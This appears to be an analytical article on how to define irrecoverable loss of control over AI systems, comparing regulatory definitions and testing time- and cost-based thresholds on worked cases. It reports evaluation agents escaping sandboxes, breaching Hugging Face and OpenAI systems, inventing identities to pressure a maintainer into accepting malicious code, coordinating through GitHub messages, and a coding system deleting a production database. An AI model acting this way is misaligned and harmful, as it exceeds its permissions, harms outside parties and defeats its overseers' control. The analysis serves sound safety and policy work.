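# Operational definitions of irrecoverable loss of control over an AI system

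## Irrecoverable loss of control and what a definition must specify

Loss of control over an AI system is a state in which the people responsible for the system cannot reliably direct, correct or halt it. Most such losses would be temporary, and many would be trivial. The severe kind is irrecoverable, meaning that nobody can regain control. Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener raised this worry in the early decades of computing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and backed by 29 national governments, now devotes a section to it. Some of the experts the report surveys consider the scenarios implausible, while others think they could end in human extinction.

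Lawmakers have started to write loss of control into rules, and Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the research organisation Apollo Research, give several examples. California's Senate Bill 53 makes it one of the critical safety incidents that AI developers must identify and report, and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI treats it as a systemic risk that companies must assess and mitigate. These duties require someone to recognise when loss of control has happened, which Stix and colleagues doubt is possible. They reviewed 130 works and found no shared definition. They found 40 scenarios that some official definition would cover, but could put an economic cost on the outcome of only 12.

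### Halting, correcting and recovering

An AI model is a large file of numbers that many machines can run at the same time, and each running instance is a copy. Halting a system means stopping every running copy that the definition covers. Correcting it means making a lasting change to its behaviour by retraining, restricting or replacing it.

People can have either ability without the other. Engineers may be able to switch a system off but find that it behaves just as badly each time they switch it back on. A hospital may depend on a system so heavily that nobody dares stop it, even though the hospital's engineers can still retrain it overnight. From here on, "recovery" means that the named people can do both again.

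This makes recovery more demanding than an end to the emergency. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, splits the response to a runaway system into containment and threat neutralization. Containment stops the incident by going after what the system needs in order to run, such as data centres, networks and electricity. A contained system may still exist, with dormant copies on scattered devices, and if the responders lift the containment before they have dealt with those copies they are back where they began. A halt that lasts only while the network is down is therefore no recovery. (Gruetzemacher keeps the word "recovery" for a later stage, the repair of the damage to society. That is a separate matter, since a company may regain full control of a system that has already wrecked a power grid.)

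Some definitions combine control over the system with the ability to undo the damage. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* defines control as lost once the operator can no longer "prevent, constrain, or revert" unwanted outcomes. Read literally, an operator who has switched everything off but cannot restore deleted records might still have lost control.

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) borrows the idea of a control structure from safety engineering. A controller, which may be a person or an organisation, monitors a process through sensors and acts on it through actuators to keep it within bounds called safety constraints. Control is lost once the process runs outside those bounds. A halt order can fail on the actuator side, because it never reaches some copy of the AI system,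 or on the sensor side, because nobody knows that the copy exists. The sensor failure is the harder one for a definition of recovery to handle, because the operator may believe that every copy has stopped when some are still running. The control structure is useful for identifying when control is lost, but much less so for identifying when the loss is irrecoverable, which requires a further test.

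### Why two observers must classify the event alike

A risk estimate is a probability attached to an event, so it needs to specify the event. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that even a five percent probability of the worst case should compel decision-makers to treat loss of control as a security priority. That may be right, but if one official takes the worst case to mean human extinction and another takes it to mean a month of chaos in the banking system, they have received different estimates, and neither can later check whether the figure was accurate.

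An ambiguous definition of loss of control makes forecasts hard to score consistently. Forecasts are often scored by squaring the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster gives loss of control a probability of 10%, and something ambiguous then occurs. The forecast scores 0.81 if the event is counted as loss of control and 0.01 if it is not, so the classification alone changes the score by a factor of 81.

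Real tallies are already open to this problem. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, counted 11.3 loss-of-control incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August 2026, up from an earlier peak of 10.5 a day in March, as Hindustan Times reported. That makes about 340 in a month. The newspaper explains such incidents as acts outside a system's intended rules, goals or oversight which make it difficult for operators to stop, steer or reverse what the system does. Six months earlier the *International AI Safety Report 2026* had described loss of control as a hypothesised scenario, for which current systems lacked the capabilities. These two claims look like a flat contradiction. They are about different events, and both could be correct. (The tally also covers only incidents that somebody reported, so part of any rise may come from wider use of AI agents or closer attention to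 them.)

Suppose the August rate held for a year, giving roughly 4,100 incidents, with a 5% chance that at least one was an irrecoverable loss of control. If the incidents were independent and equally dangerous, each would have about a one in 80,000 chance of being irrecoverable, and the expected number of irrecoverable losses would be about 0.05. If two observers disagreed over the classification of just one incident in a thousand, they would dispute about four cases that year, roughly 80 times the expected number of real ones. Rare events therefore need much sharper definitions than common ones, and irrecoverable loss of control, if it is possible at all, is presumably rare.

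More practically, Stix and colleagues fear that a loose definition will lead to "crying wolf". If officials hear of a loss of control every day and each one turns out to be minor, they may start to see the whole risk as speculative and miss an early warning that matters.

People can agree on the facts of an incident and still classify it differently. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. The breach ran from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, calls the affair a significant loss of control and has asked at what point someone should have known that the agents had got out. Those who accept these dates could still disagree over whether control was lost on 11 July, when the breach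 began, or on 19 July, when OpenAI noticed a problem. That eight-day gap matters for a definition that counts days.

A definition of irrecoverable loss of control should let two observers who have the same records and do not confer reach the same verdict on whether the event occurred, even if they disagree about how probable it was. Agreement alone does not make a definition good, because observers would also agree under a definition based on something irrelevant, such as the day of the week the loss of control began.

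### The published definitions

*Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre in Beijing, found no definition of loss of control over AI in the Chinese-language literature. It distinguishes two senses of the ordinary word. The first is that a thing no longer works according to its rules or to what people want, and the second is that people can no longer control it. An AI system that cheats on a test is out of control in the first sense, but not in the second if its developer can still switch it off.

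English-language definitions often fail to distinguish the two senses. A bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, which Stix and colleagues quote, lists seven alternative conditions. The first covers a system that behaves contrary to its designers' instructions. By this wording, a loss of control occurs whenever a chatbot ignores a request.

The EU's Code of Practice is closer to the second sense, referring to risks from humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". It does not mention recovery, so a loss that lasts ten minutes qualifies. Stix and colleagues think the Code's wording already covers past incidents, such as a system that cheated to get a high test score and a coding system that wiped a company's production database after being explicitly told to change nothing. Both arguably show humans failing to direct a system reliably.

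The International AI Safety Report of 2025 used a stricter definition, limited to scenarios in which AI systems are outside anyone's control and there is "no clear path" to regaining it. Wiping a database would not count, since regaining control afterwards was simple. But Stix and colleagues observe that the phrase leaves unclear whether a loss counts when recovery is possible but very hard and expensive. "No clear path" also describes what people can see at the time, and a path may exist that nobody has spotted.

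The *International AI Safety Report 2026* changed the wording. Its definition still requires that systems operate outside anyone's control, but regaining control must be "either extremely costly or impossible". The definition therefore includes cases where recovery is possible but extremely costly, a question the earlier edition left open.

The 2026 wording adds some cases and removes others. Suppose the only remedy for a runaway system is to shut off a country's electricity for a month, and everyone knows it. The path to regaining control is clear but ruinously costly, so the case meets the 2026 definition but not the 2025 one. Now suppose engineers have no idea how to stop a system until someone finds an easy fix on the third day. Until then there was no clear path, so the case met the 2025 definition. Under the 2026 wording, irrecoverable loss of control never occurred, because regaining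 control turned out to be neither costly nor impossible. Nobody could have known that on day two.

Gruetzemacher adopts the 2026 definition and argues that a loss of control from which recovery is extremely costly needs a response plan, while one from which recovery is impossible needs prevention. He adds that preparation can move a case from "impossible" to "extremely costly", for instance if engineers have fitted power plants with rapid-shutdown controls that only a human can work by hand. This matters for any definition because whether an AI system's escape is irrecoverable would depend on what people had installed beforehand, even if the system and its behavior were the same.

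*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, published in July with Stephen Casper, Sören Mindermann and Oskar Galeev as lead writers and more than 100 contributors, keeps the International Report's older wording, in which systems come to operate "outside of human control, with no clear path to regaining control". It covers both people passively ceding control and systems actively undermining it, while the International Report concentrates on active loss. The Singapore document's research priorities include defining "clear, operationalizable red lines" for capabilities and behaviours that undermine control, which implies that such lines are still missing.

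The latest of these definitions comes from a UN panel of 40 experts set up by the General Assembly. On 21 September 2026 the panel released its first thematic brief, on the Hugging Face breach. The press release for the brief, the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), defines loss of control as humans being unable to "reliably direct, constrain or stop" an autonomous AI system. The EU wording is similar but has "modify" instead of "constrain". This makes some difference, because a firewall constrains a system without modifying it. The UN definition does not require the loss of control to be irrecoverable, and the panel expressly makes no prediction of severe loss of control. Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained* described the definition as a "practical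 threshold". It is practical in that it could apply to events happening now, but the threshold is imprecise because nobody has said how often a halt must work to count as reliable.

| Definition | What people have lost | Condition on getting it back | Must the loss be irrecoverable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | None | No |
| International AI Safety Report of 2025 | Anyone's control | No clear path | Only if "no clear path" means "no path" |
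| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Anyone's control | Extremely costly or impossible | No, a very costly recovery is enough |
| *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* | Human control | No clear path | Only if "no clear path" means "no path" |
| UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | Ability to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system | None | No |

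None of the five requires irrecoverability outright, but older and less official wordings sometimes do. The Gladstone Action Plan of 2024, which Stix and colleagues also quote, describes a system so capable that it "escapes all human efforts to contain its impact". This wording is strict, but it is hard to apply to a case in which people made no effort to contain the impact.

The drafters had some reason to be vague. A code that obliges companies to manage a risk should cover small failures, because they come before large ones, and the International Report has to accommodate experts who disagree about whether loss of control is possible. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that much of this literature has a more basic problem, which is that it does not define control and so cannot specify exactly what people lose. The paper also argues that, contrary to the popular image of an AI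 takeover, humans can lose control through enough disruption, without any AI gaining it. A definition of irrecoverable loss should therefore depend on what people can still do, and need not mention what the machine has taken.

### A general form with blanks

All of these definitions, and the sharper ones that somebody might write, fit into a single sentence:

*Control over a system is recoverable at time t if some response open to people A, costing at most B, returns the system to control within time T with probability at least p.*

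A loss of control is irrecoverable at time t when no response meets that description. In symbols, let R be the set of responses open to A at time t. For each response r in R, let C(r) be what it costs and D(r) the delay until control returns, with D(r) infinite if control never does. Control is recoverable at t if at least one r in R satisfies

P( C(r) ≤ B and D(r) ≤ T ) ≥ p

and the loss is irrecoverable if the probability on the left falls short of p for every r in R.

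A definition must specify the time t at which recoverability is judged, because a loss that is easy to undo in its first minute may be impossible to undo a week later. In the Hugging Face case, t could be the moment the agents got out or the moment OpenAI noticed, eight days later.

A is the set of people whose responses count. The phrase "anyone's control" in the International Report makes A everybody. Under that wording, if criminals steal a model and run it competently, nobody has lost control of it, even though the company that built it has. The choice of A also determines which remedies are available. The same escape may be recoverable for a government, which can order a blackout, and irrecoverable for a software company, which cannot.

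The definition must also specify what counts as "some response open to" those people. An available response is a course of action that they know of, are able to take and are permitted to take. Without the knowledge requirement, almost any loss would count as recoverable, because some fix would have worked if anyone had thought of it. Without the permission requirement, the operator's options would include sabotaging its own customers. The definition must also allow a response to be a plan made up of several actions. For example, if a repair works 60% of the time and p is 90%, one attempt is not enough. Two independent attempts succeed with probability 84%, and three with about 94%, so control is recoverable if the people can make three attempts within time T and irrecoverable if they can make only two.

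B limits the money, labour or damage that a response may involve. It includes damage because the response itself can do harm. The most drastic measures Gruetzemacher lists include shutting down power and production, and he warns that a loss of power could directly affect life-support equipment. The 2026 report's phrase "extremely costly" implies a limit like B but gives no figure.

T is the time allowed for getting control back, and none of the five published definitions in the table sets one. The probability p is the minimum chance of success that a recovery plan must have for the loss to count as recoverable. The closest any of the definitions comes to setting p is the word "reliably" in the EU and UN texts. A definition must specify p. If any chance above zero is enough, a one-in-a-million plan makes a loss recoverable. If p is 1, hardly any loss is recoverable, because hardly any plan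 is certain to work.

A definition must also specify which copies count as part of "the system", whether restoring "control" means only halting the system or also correcting it, and how long the restored control must last.

Three kinds of definition could make irrecoverable loss of control countable, each by fixing a different condition. Under a time-bounded definition, a loss is irrecoverable if the named people have not regained control within a fixed time T, such as 30 days. Under a resource-bounded definition, a loss is irrecoverable if regaining control would take more than a fixed amount B of money, labour or damage. Under a counterfactual definition, which fixes the set of available responses, a loss is irrecoverable if no response open to the named people would have regained control, whether or not they tried.

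If a definition fixes only one of these blanks, each reader fills in the rest without saying so, and two careful observers can disagree. Raising the cost limit B or the time limit T, or adding people to A, can only turn an irrecoverable loss into a recoverable one, while raising the required probability p can only do the reverse. A company could therefore report no irrecoverable losses, without falsifying any facts, by choosing a large enough T. The word "impossible" on its own implies the most extreme value of every setting: no limit on time or cost, everyone included in A, and any chance of recovery sufficient. It is hard to see what record, short of human extinction, could establish that.

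The general form depends on what a response *would* do, whereas a time-bounded definition depends only on what happened. If the people regained control within T, some response worked, but its probability of success beforehand may have been well under p. If they did not, there may still have been a response that would have worked but that they never tried.

### A running example

An invented case can be used to compare the definitions on the same facts. An operator runs 1,000 copies of a system at one site and orders a halt at hour 0. Within the hour, 960 copies stop, but the other 40 move to machines outside the site. Thirty-six of those stop on day 9, by which time the operator has spent $40 million on the response. The last 4 stop on day 200, when total spending has reached $340 million. Cutting the site's outside network at hour 0 would have kept all 40 copies inside, but nobody did this.

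| Time | Copies still running | Spent so far |
|---|---|---|
| Hour 0, halt ordered | 1,000 | – |
| End of hour 1 | 40 | – |
| Day 9 | 4 | $40 million |
| Day 200 | 0 | $340 million |

The operator has stopped 96% of the copies after an hour and 99.6% after nine days. Stopping the remaining 0.4% takes another 191 days and $300 million, or $75 million per copy.

The published definitions are hard to apply to this case even though no numbers are missing. On day 10, the operator has stopped 996 of 1,000 copies but 4 are still running, so it is unclear whether it can "reliably" shut the system down. A cost of $340 million is certainly "extremely costly" for a university laboratory, but arguably not for one of the largest technology companies. Whether there was a "clear path" on day 100 depends on what the searchers had found by then, since an observer that day could not have known that the case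 would end well on day 200.

The network cut is an even harder case. It would have worked, but it is unclear whether anyone at the site knew of it at hour 0, had the means to do it and had permission to cut off whatever else was using the connection.

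## Definitions that set a time limit

A time-bounded definition counts a loss of control as irrecoverable if it lasts longer than a set limit, T. A loss that begins at time s and ends with recovery at time e meets the definition if e − s is greater than T. If control has not been recovered, the loss meets the definition as soon as more than T has passed since s.

An observer needs only a dated log to apply this rule, and doesn't have to estimate what a recovery would have cost or debate what the responders might have tried. A drawback is that the rule doesn't consider why control stayed lost. If two companies' systems are still running at the deadline, both cases are classified the same way, even if one company gave up after a day and the other searched around the clock.

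Take the running example, and suppose that only a complete halt counts as recovery. With T at 72 hours the loss counts, because the 40 escaped copies are still running on day 3. With T at 30 days it counts again, because 4 copies are left. With T at 365 days it does not count, because the last copy stopped 165 days before the deadline. (If the definition tolerates four copies left running, recovery moves to day 9 and the 30-day verdict flips, which is a problem of partial control.)

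The choice of limit also affects when an official can classify the loss. With a limit of 72 hours, the official can do so on day 3, and with a limit of 30 days, on day 30. With a limit of a year, the official has to wait until day 200, when the last copies stop and the loss proves recoverable. An official can rule out an irrecoverable loss as soon as control is recovered within T, but can confirm one only after all of T has passed.

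### A deadline in place of "never"

A loss of control is irrecoverable if control will never return, which logs cannot establish. Definitions with a time limit therefore use a period T in place of "never". Counting a loss as irrecoverable once T has passed means predicting that it will not end, and the accuracy of that prediction depends on how quickly temporary losses end.

Suppose there are 10,000 losses of control, of which 100 never end. The other 9,900 last ten days on average, with a constant daily chance of ending. A three-day limit would classify 7,434 losses as irrecoverable, with about 73 temporary losses for every permanent one. A 30-day limit would classify 593 as irrecoverable, of which about one in six is permanent. A 90-day limit would classify 101 as irrecoverable, of which about one is temporary.

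Now suppose that 100 of the 9,900 temporary losses are stubborn and last 200 days on average, while the rest behave as before.

| Time limit T | Losses counted, no stubborn cases | Losses counted, 100 stubborn cases | Losses that never end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72 hours | 7,434 | 7,459 | 100 |
| 30 days | 593 | 674 | 100 |
| 90 days | 101 | 165 | 100 |
| 365 days | 100 | 116 | 100 |

The stubborn cases hardly change the count at 72 hours, but at 90 days nearly two fifths of the counted losses are wrong because of them. The required length of T therefore depends on these cases, which are only one loss in a hundred and will have the fewest records. The running example is one of them.

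The drawback of a long T is that it delays classification. With a one-year limit, a tally made at the end of 2026 could not include any loss that began in 2026, however hopeless recovery looked. If a law attached duties to the classification, such as an obligation to call in outside help, those duties would not apply until a year after the loss began.

Officials can reduce the trade-off by publishing counts for several time limits, such as 3, 30 and 365 days. A loss still open after 365 days appears in all three counts. A government could act on the 3-day count and reserve the word "irrecoverable" for the 365-day count.

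The official must still decide what to do with an entry that turns out to be wrong. In the running example, an official with a 30-day limit records an irrecoverable loss on day 30, and the operator regains control on day 200. If the entry stays, the register lists a recovered loss as irrecoverable. If the official deletes it, observers who consult the register before and after the deletion will report different totals for the same month.

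### "Permanent" in medicine

Doctors have already had this difficulty with the vegetative state, in which a patient has cycles of sleep and waking but shows no sign of awareness. In 1994 the Multi-Society Task Force on PVS, which represented several American medical societies, set out when doctors could call the state permanent. The limit was 12 months after a traumatic injury, such as a blow to the head in a car crash, and 3 months after other causes, such as a cardiac arrest that starves the brain of oxygen. The task force set a longer limit for traumatic injuries because those patients tend to go on recovering for longer.

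The task force used "permanent" to mean that recovery after these limits was exceedingly unlikely. But the word suggests that recovery is impossible, and some patients did recover later. In 2018 a US guideline led by the American Academy of Neurology recommended replacing it with "chronic", together with the length of time the state has lasted. A patient whom doctors would once have called permanently vegetative is now in a chronic vegetative state of, say, 14 months. A later recovery would not make that description false, because it reports a duration and leaves the prognosis to a separate judgment.

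Anyone who counts losses of control can use the same fix. "Not recovered after 30 days" will always be true of the running example, even after day 200, whereas "irrecoverable" will not. However, the count no longer shows whether control will ever return, so that has to be determined by other means.

Medical practice also suggests that different kinds of loss may need different values of T. An agent loose inside a single company's network might need a shorter limit than copies scattered over machines in many countries, just as the task force set a shorter limit for cardiac arrest than for a car crash. The task force had records of hundreds of patients whom doctors had followed for months, and its successors still had to revise its limits. Nobody has a comparable set of AI loss-of-control cases with long follow-up, so any T that a regulator picks today is a guess about how the chance of recovery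 changes over time.

Applying a label can also help make it true. A family told that a patient's condition is "permanent" may agree to stop artificial feeding, and a patient who then dies can no longer prove the label wrong by recovering. An operator told that a loss of control is "irrecoverable" may call off the search on day 30. If the last four copies are then still running on day 200, the classification appears correct. That is a good reason to separate the classification from the decision about whether to keep trying.

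### Deadlines tied to the harm

T can differ between systems. *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, an October 2026 opinion article in Eurasia Review on military uses of AI, proposes that accountable people must be able to prevent, interrupt or contain an AI system's consequential unauthorised actions "within the time the mission requires", and that if they cannot, control has failed for that operation.

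The paper describes a hypothetical logistics system that redirects military shipments. An operator finds that its data are unreliable and suspends its authority. The main screen shows that the order was received, but a delegated agent keeps issuing changes through a separate service until it is too late to cancel them safely. Keeping control depends on the whole response, which includes detecting the problem, deciding what to do, delivering the intervention and confirming that it worked. If the shipments leave in 30 minutes, and staff need 20 minutes to notice the problem, 5 to decide and 10 to reach every process, the response takes 35 minutes and control fails even though each step succeeds.

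The paper rejects any single time limit because checking an administrative recommendation and containing a dangerous industrial command make very different demands. This is the main argument for tying the time limit T to the harm, and it is a strong one. A 72-hour limit is useless in a chemical plant where the harm comes within four minutes, and far too strict for software that drafts memos.

But the proposal tests operational control. The same article treats a failed intervention and a system that no one can bring back under control as different levels of failure, and the deadline detects the first. In the shipping example, the operators regain control of the system at minute 35 and can then direct it, retrain it or switch it off. The shipments cannot be recovered, but the loss of control is over, so a definition of irrecoverable loss of control based on this deadline would wrongly include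 cases where only the damage is irreversible.

It would also miss some cases, such as a copy that sits idle for two years on a rented server where nobody can reach it. The copy takes no consequential action, so it overruns no mission deadline. Under a fixed limit of one year, it would count as an irrecoverable loss of control, and it probably should.

The organisation that runs the system is usually best placed to set the deadline because it knows the hazards, but it also has the most to gain from a generous one. Two observers applying the definition will agree only if the organisation has written the deadline down beforehand, and they also need some assurance that it is realistic. Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* describes stand-down drills that could help provide this assurance.

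### When the clock starts

A definition with a fixed T also needs to specify when counting starts. It could start at the onset of the loss, when somebody detects it, or when somebody first orders the system to stop. In the running example these times nearly coincide, because the 40 copies left the site within an hour of the order. If they had left 170 days before the order, the loss would have lasted 370 days counted from its onset, and by that count it would be irrecoverable even with T set at a year.

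The Hugging Face breach of July 2026 shows how far apart the three can be. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit weaknesses in software, inside an environment that was supposed to keep them off the internet. According to OpenAI, they went after Hugging Face because they inferred that it might hold the answers. The technical report that OpenAI published in August includes a timeline to the minute, in UTC:

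- On 8 July at 00:06, agents reached the public internet.
- On 11 July at 04:38, a Hugging Face server first gave up internal data to them.
- On 19 July at 12:03, OpenAI received the alert that began its response.
- On 19 July at 17:37, its staff began stopping the test runs.

The breach has at least two onset dates. Hugging Face's reconstruction, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), covers about 17,600 actions between 02:28 on 9 July and 14:14 on 13 July. It begins two days before OpenAI's date for the compromise because it includes what the agents did on an outside machine they had taken over as a staging post. Both dates are accurate for what they describe. The last recorded action came 108 hours after the earlier onset and 58 hours after the later one, so with T at 72 hours the breach counts only if Hugging Face's date is used.

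Detection is no easier to date, because the date depends on whose detection counts. On 16 July, Hugging Face wrote in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week" and removed the attacker's foothold. It had therefore detected the intrusion days before OpenAI's alert. Hugging Face knew that an autonomous AI system had attacked it but did not know whose. OpenAI found evidence of the connection only on 20 July.

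OpenAI had also seen warning signs much earlier. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged agents scanning the internal research network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, after an outage, they found that agents had gained administrator-level control of a server that supplied software packages to the tests. OpenAI took the server offline, rebuilt it, and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July, but agents were on the internet again just after midnight.

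A time-bounded definition needs a relapse rule to settle whether 27 June is the detection date for the July loss. OpenAI treats the June events as a separate episode, and it had some grounds to do so, because the rebuild came in between and the July agents used a different weakness. But the July agents were taking the same kind of test, got out through the same kind of server, and again turned it into a message board for coordinating with each other. If, for example, control counts as regained only when it lasts 14 days, June and July are one loss and the clock starts in June.

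Starting the time limit at the first order to stop avoids most of the investigation needed to establish a start time, but it lets the operator control whether the limit starts. Nobody gave an order on 27 June, so under this definition the time limit never started. A company could avoid recording a loss of control by never ordering a system to stop.

The detection clock has a milder version of the same fault, because slow detection can shorten the measured loss. OpenAI says that the monitoring it has since deployed would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The clock would then have started by about 10 July instead of 19 July. OpenAI would presumably have ended the episode sooner too, but if a company responds slowly in any case, better monitoring makes the measured loss longer.

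### What stops the clock

Stopping the clock when the attack ended would mark when Hugging Face got its servers back, but at that point nobody had gained control over the agents, which Hugging Face could neither halt nor retrain. The last action that Hugging Face recovered dates from 13 July. In its first public statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) credited Hugging Face with detecting and stopping the activity on its own infrastructure.

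On 19 July, agents were still loose inside OpenAI's own systems, where they gained administrator access to a cluster of machines. Some of them ran on a different model and got in with keys that earlier agents had left behind. Stuart Russell counts this as part of the same loss of control. Hindustan Times reported his description of agents that escaped, broke into Hugging Face and then came back to take over part of OpenAI. An observer who stopped watching on 13 July would have missed the part of the episode that happened inside OpenAI.

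OpenAI says that by 23 July it had reports that all workloads involving the model family were shut down, and that it had locked away the model files. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model at issue and of the models derived from it. On 29 July it shut down another checkpoint, a saved version of a model from the same family, which it had found in the meantime and describes as low-traffic.

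| Clock starts | Last recorded action at Hugging Face, 13 July | Model family reported shut down, by 23 July | Last checkpoint shut down, 29 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| First alert about the tests, 27 June | 16 days | 26 days | 32 days |
| Internet access after the rebuild, 8 July | 5.6 days | 15 days | 21 days |
| First data taken from Hugging Face, 11 July | 2.4 days | 12 days | 18 days |
| Alert that began the response, 19 July | – | 4 days | 10 days |

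The durations for 23 July are upper limits, since OpenAI says only that the shutdown was complete by then. One cell is empty because its end point comes before its start point. With T at 72 hours, the breach counts as irrecoverable under almost every combination, which is absurd for an episode that ended within the month, and with T at a year it counts as irrecoverable under none. At 30 days, the result depends on a single cell, the one that starts with the June alert and ends with the last checkpoint.

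That cell also shows how a verdict can change after the deadline has passed. Thirty days from 27 June is 27 July. An auditor who looked at the case on 28 July would have found that OpenAI had stopped everything on 25 July, with two days to spare. The next day OpenAI shut down the extra checkpoint, and on the strictest reading the deadline had been missed after all. (It is a very strict reading, because being switched on is not the same as being out of control.)

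So a recovery should count only if there is evidence for it, and the operator's belief that everything has stopped is weak evidence. The Eurasia Review article usefully calls control during this interval "unverified". It argues that the organisation should have to show, from records the AI cannot alter, that its authority over the system is enforceable. When counting cases, it seems best to keep each one open until such records exist and then date the recovery to when it happened. If the recovery were dated to the audit instead, a slow audit could cause a prompt recovery to be counted as an irrecoverable loss.

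The dates in the table all record when OpenAI acted, so they don't show whether it could already have stopped the runs on 27 June.

### A loss that ended within an hour of detection

Two weeks after the Hugging Face breach, a similar incident occurred at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *Incident Report* describes an exercise in which seven models attacked two simulated computer networks over 122 runs. In 10 of the runs, an agent also acted against real people and organisations on the internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's model Mythos 5. In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to press a maintainer into approving it, but a maintainer refused.

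The activity ran from 25 to 28 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Within an hour of the alert, AISI had ended every run and isolated the machines.

The loss lasted less than an hour from detection, which is shorter than any sensible T. AISI gives the date of the first action but not the time of day, so the loss lasted between 48 and 85 hours from onset. With a limit of 72 hours counted from onset, we can't tell from the published dates whether the case counts. If it does, the definition classifies as irrecoverable a loss of control that AISI ended within an hour of detecting it.

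AISI's agents ran for days because nobody was watching them closely. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and it admits that its monitoring was not built to follow an evaluation as it ran. The alert came after three days, and stopping the agents then took an hour. If the alert had come after 31 days, a 30-day limit counted from onset would have classed the loss of control as irrecoverable, even though the agents could be stopped in an hour. This seems a decisive objection to counting from onset, at least if "irrecoverable" is meant to describe whether control can be recovered.

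The one-hour figure covers only the halt. One agent had left public messages on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, offering to collaborate with other agents and explaining how to reuse the accounts it had set up. Later agents found the instructions and followed them. AISI worked with GitHub to remove this material before publishing its account. The material didn't delay the halt because it wasn't a running copy of an agent. But a new run of the same test with the same internet access could have continued from where the old one stopped, so a definition that requires lasting control would have to date recovery later than the halt.

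A reasonable compromise is to start the clock when someone first orders the system to stop, or a fixed interval (such as 24 hours) after anyone first detects the loss, whichever comes sooner. An operator then cannot delay the clock by not ordering a stop, and a loss that ends as soon as someone tries to end it does not count. A 24-hour interval would have started the clock for OpenAI on 28 June, if the alert on 27 June counts as detection.

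The compromise fails when nobody notices the loss of control, which is the sensor failure described earlier and arguably the most worrying case. If the clock started at onset, the loss would at least count once someone discovered it.

Since no single starting point handles both kinds of case, it makes sense to record two durations for each loss: the time until somebody noticed it, and the time from then until control returned. At AISI, noticing the loss took two to three and a half days and regaining control took under an hour. At OpenAI, counting from 8 July, noticing the loss took eleven and a half days, and regaining control took between a few days and ten days, depending on which shutdown counts as the return of control.

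## Definitions that set a limit on cost and effort

A resource-bounded definition treats a loss of control as irrecoverable if regaining control would take more than a set budget. Unlike a time limit, a budget distinguishes a company that could have stopped its system for $10,000 but never tried from one that has spent heavily and still cannot stop its system.

In the running example, the operator spends $40 million by day 9 and $340 million by day 200, when the last copies stop. The loss counts as irrecoverable if B is $100 million, but not if B is $1 billion.

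Both verdicts assume that nobody could have stopped the copies for much less. The rule depends on what recovery would cost, which may be more than the operator spent. If the operator gives up after spending $90 million, the loss still counts under a $100 million limit, because finishing would have cost $340 million. Someone has to estimate that figure, and the estimate is least reliable when the operator has stopped looking. If the operator keeps going and spends at a steady rate after day 9, the total passes $100 million on about day 47.

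Whether the loss counts as irrecoverable also depends on when the observer estimates the cost of recovery. At hour 0 the operator could have cut the site's outside network, presumably for far less than $100 million, and kept all 40 copies inside. An hour later, the expensive search was the only option left. Under a $100 million limit, the case therefore goes from recoverable to irrecoverable within an hour.

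It also matters whether the budget B includes money already spent. Suppose that on day 9 the operator has spent $40 million and needs another $300 million. If B is $320 million, the loss counts as irrecoverable when B covers the whole response, but not when it covers only the remaining cost. For a tally of irrecoverable losses, counting the whole response is better, because otherwise almost every loss becomes recoverable shortly before it ends. An operator deciding on day 9 whether to continue should ignore the $40 million, which is gone either way.

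### What goes into the budget

Regaining control can require money and specialist labour, destroy computing equipment, interrupt services that people rely on and cause deaths. A definition can either express all of these as a sum of money or give each its own limit.

Converting harms such as deaths into money requires exchange rates, which differ between countries. The US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at roughly $13 million, while British transport planners use a figure nearer $3 million. If a blackout that stops a runaway system costs $30 million and kills eight people, its total cost is $134 million at the American rate and $54 million at the British rate, so it exceeds a $100 million limit only at the American rate.

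Specialist labour is also hard to convert into a dollar figure because more money may not produce more of it. If only 50 people understand a system well enough to hunt for its copies and the job takes 600 person-months, it will last a year whatever they are paid. A definition with a separate limit on specialist time would account for this, unlike one with a single dollar limit.

If a definition sets separate limits, a loss counts as irrecoverable when every available response exceeds at least one of them. This removes the need for exchange rates, but the drafters have to agree on five numbers instead of one, and slightly exceeding any one limit can determine whether the loss counts as irrecoverable.

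Governments have already chosen some dollar thresholds for other purposes. Stix and colleagues draw on the Strategic National Risk Assessment, a 2011 US exercise that set out how bad an event must be to count as national. Earthquakes, floods, hurricanes and cyberattacks on physical infrastructure qualified at $100 million in direct economic losses, and cyberattacks on data at $1 billion. The running example's $340 million falls between the two. But both thresholds measure the damage an event does, not the cost of stopping it, which can be very high even when the damage is small.

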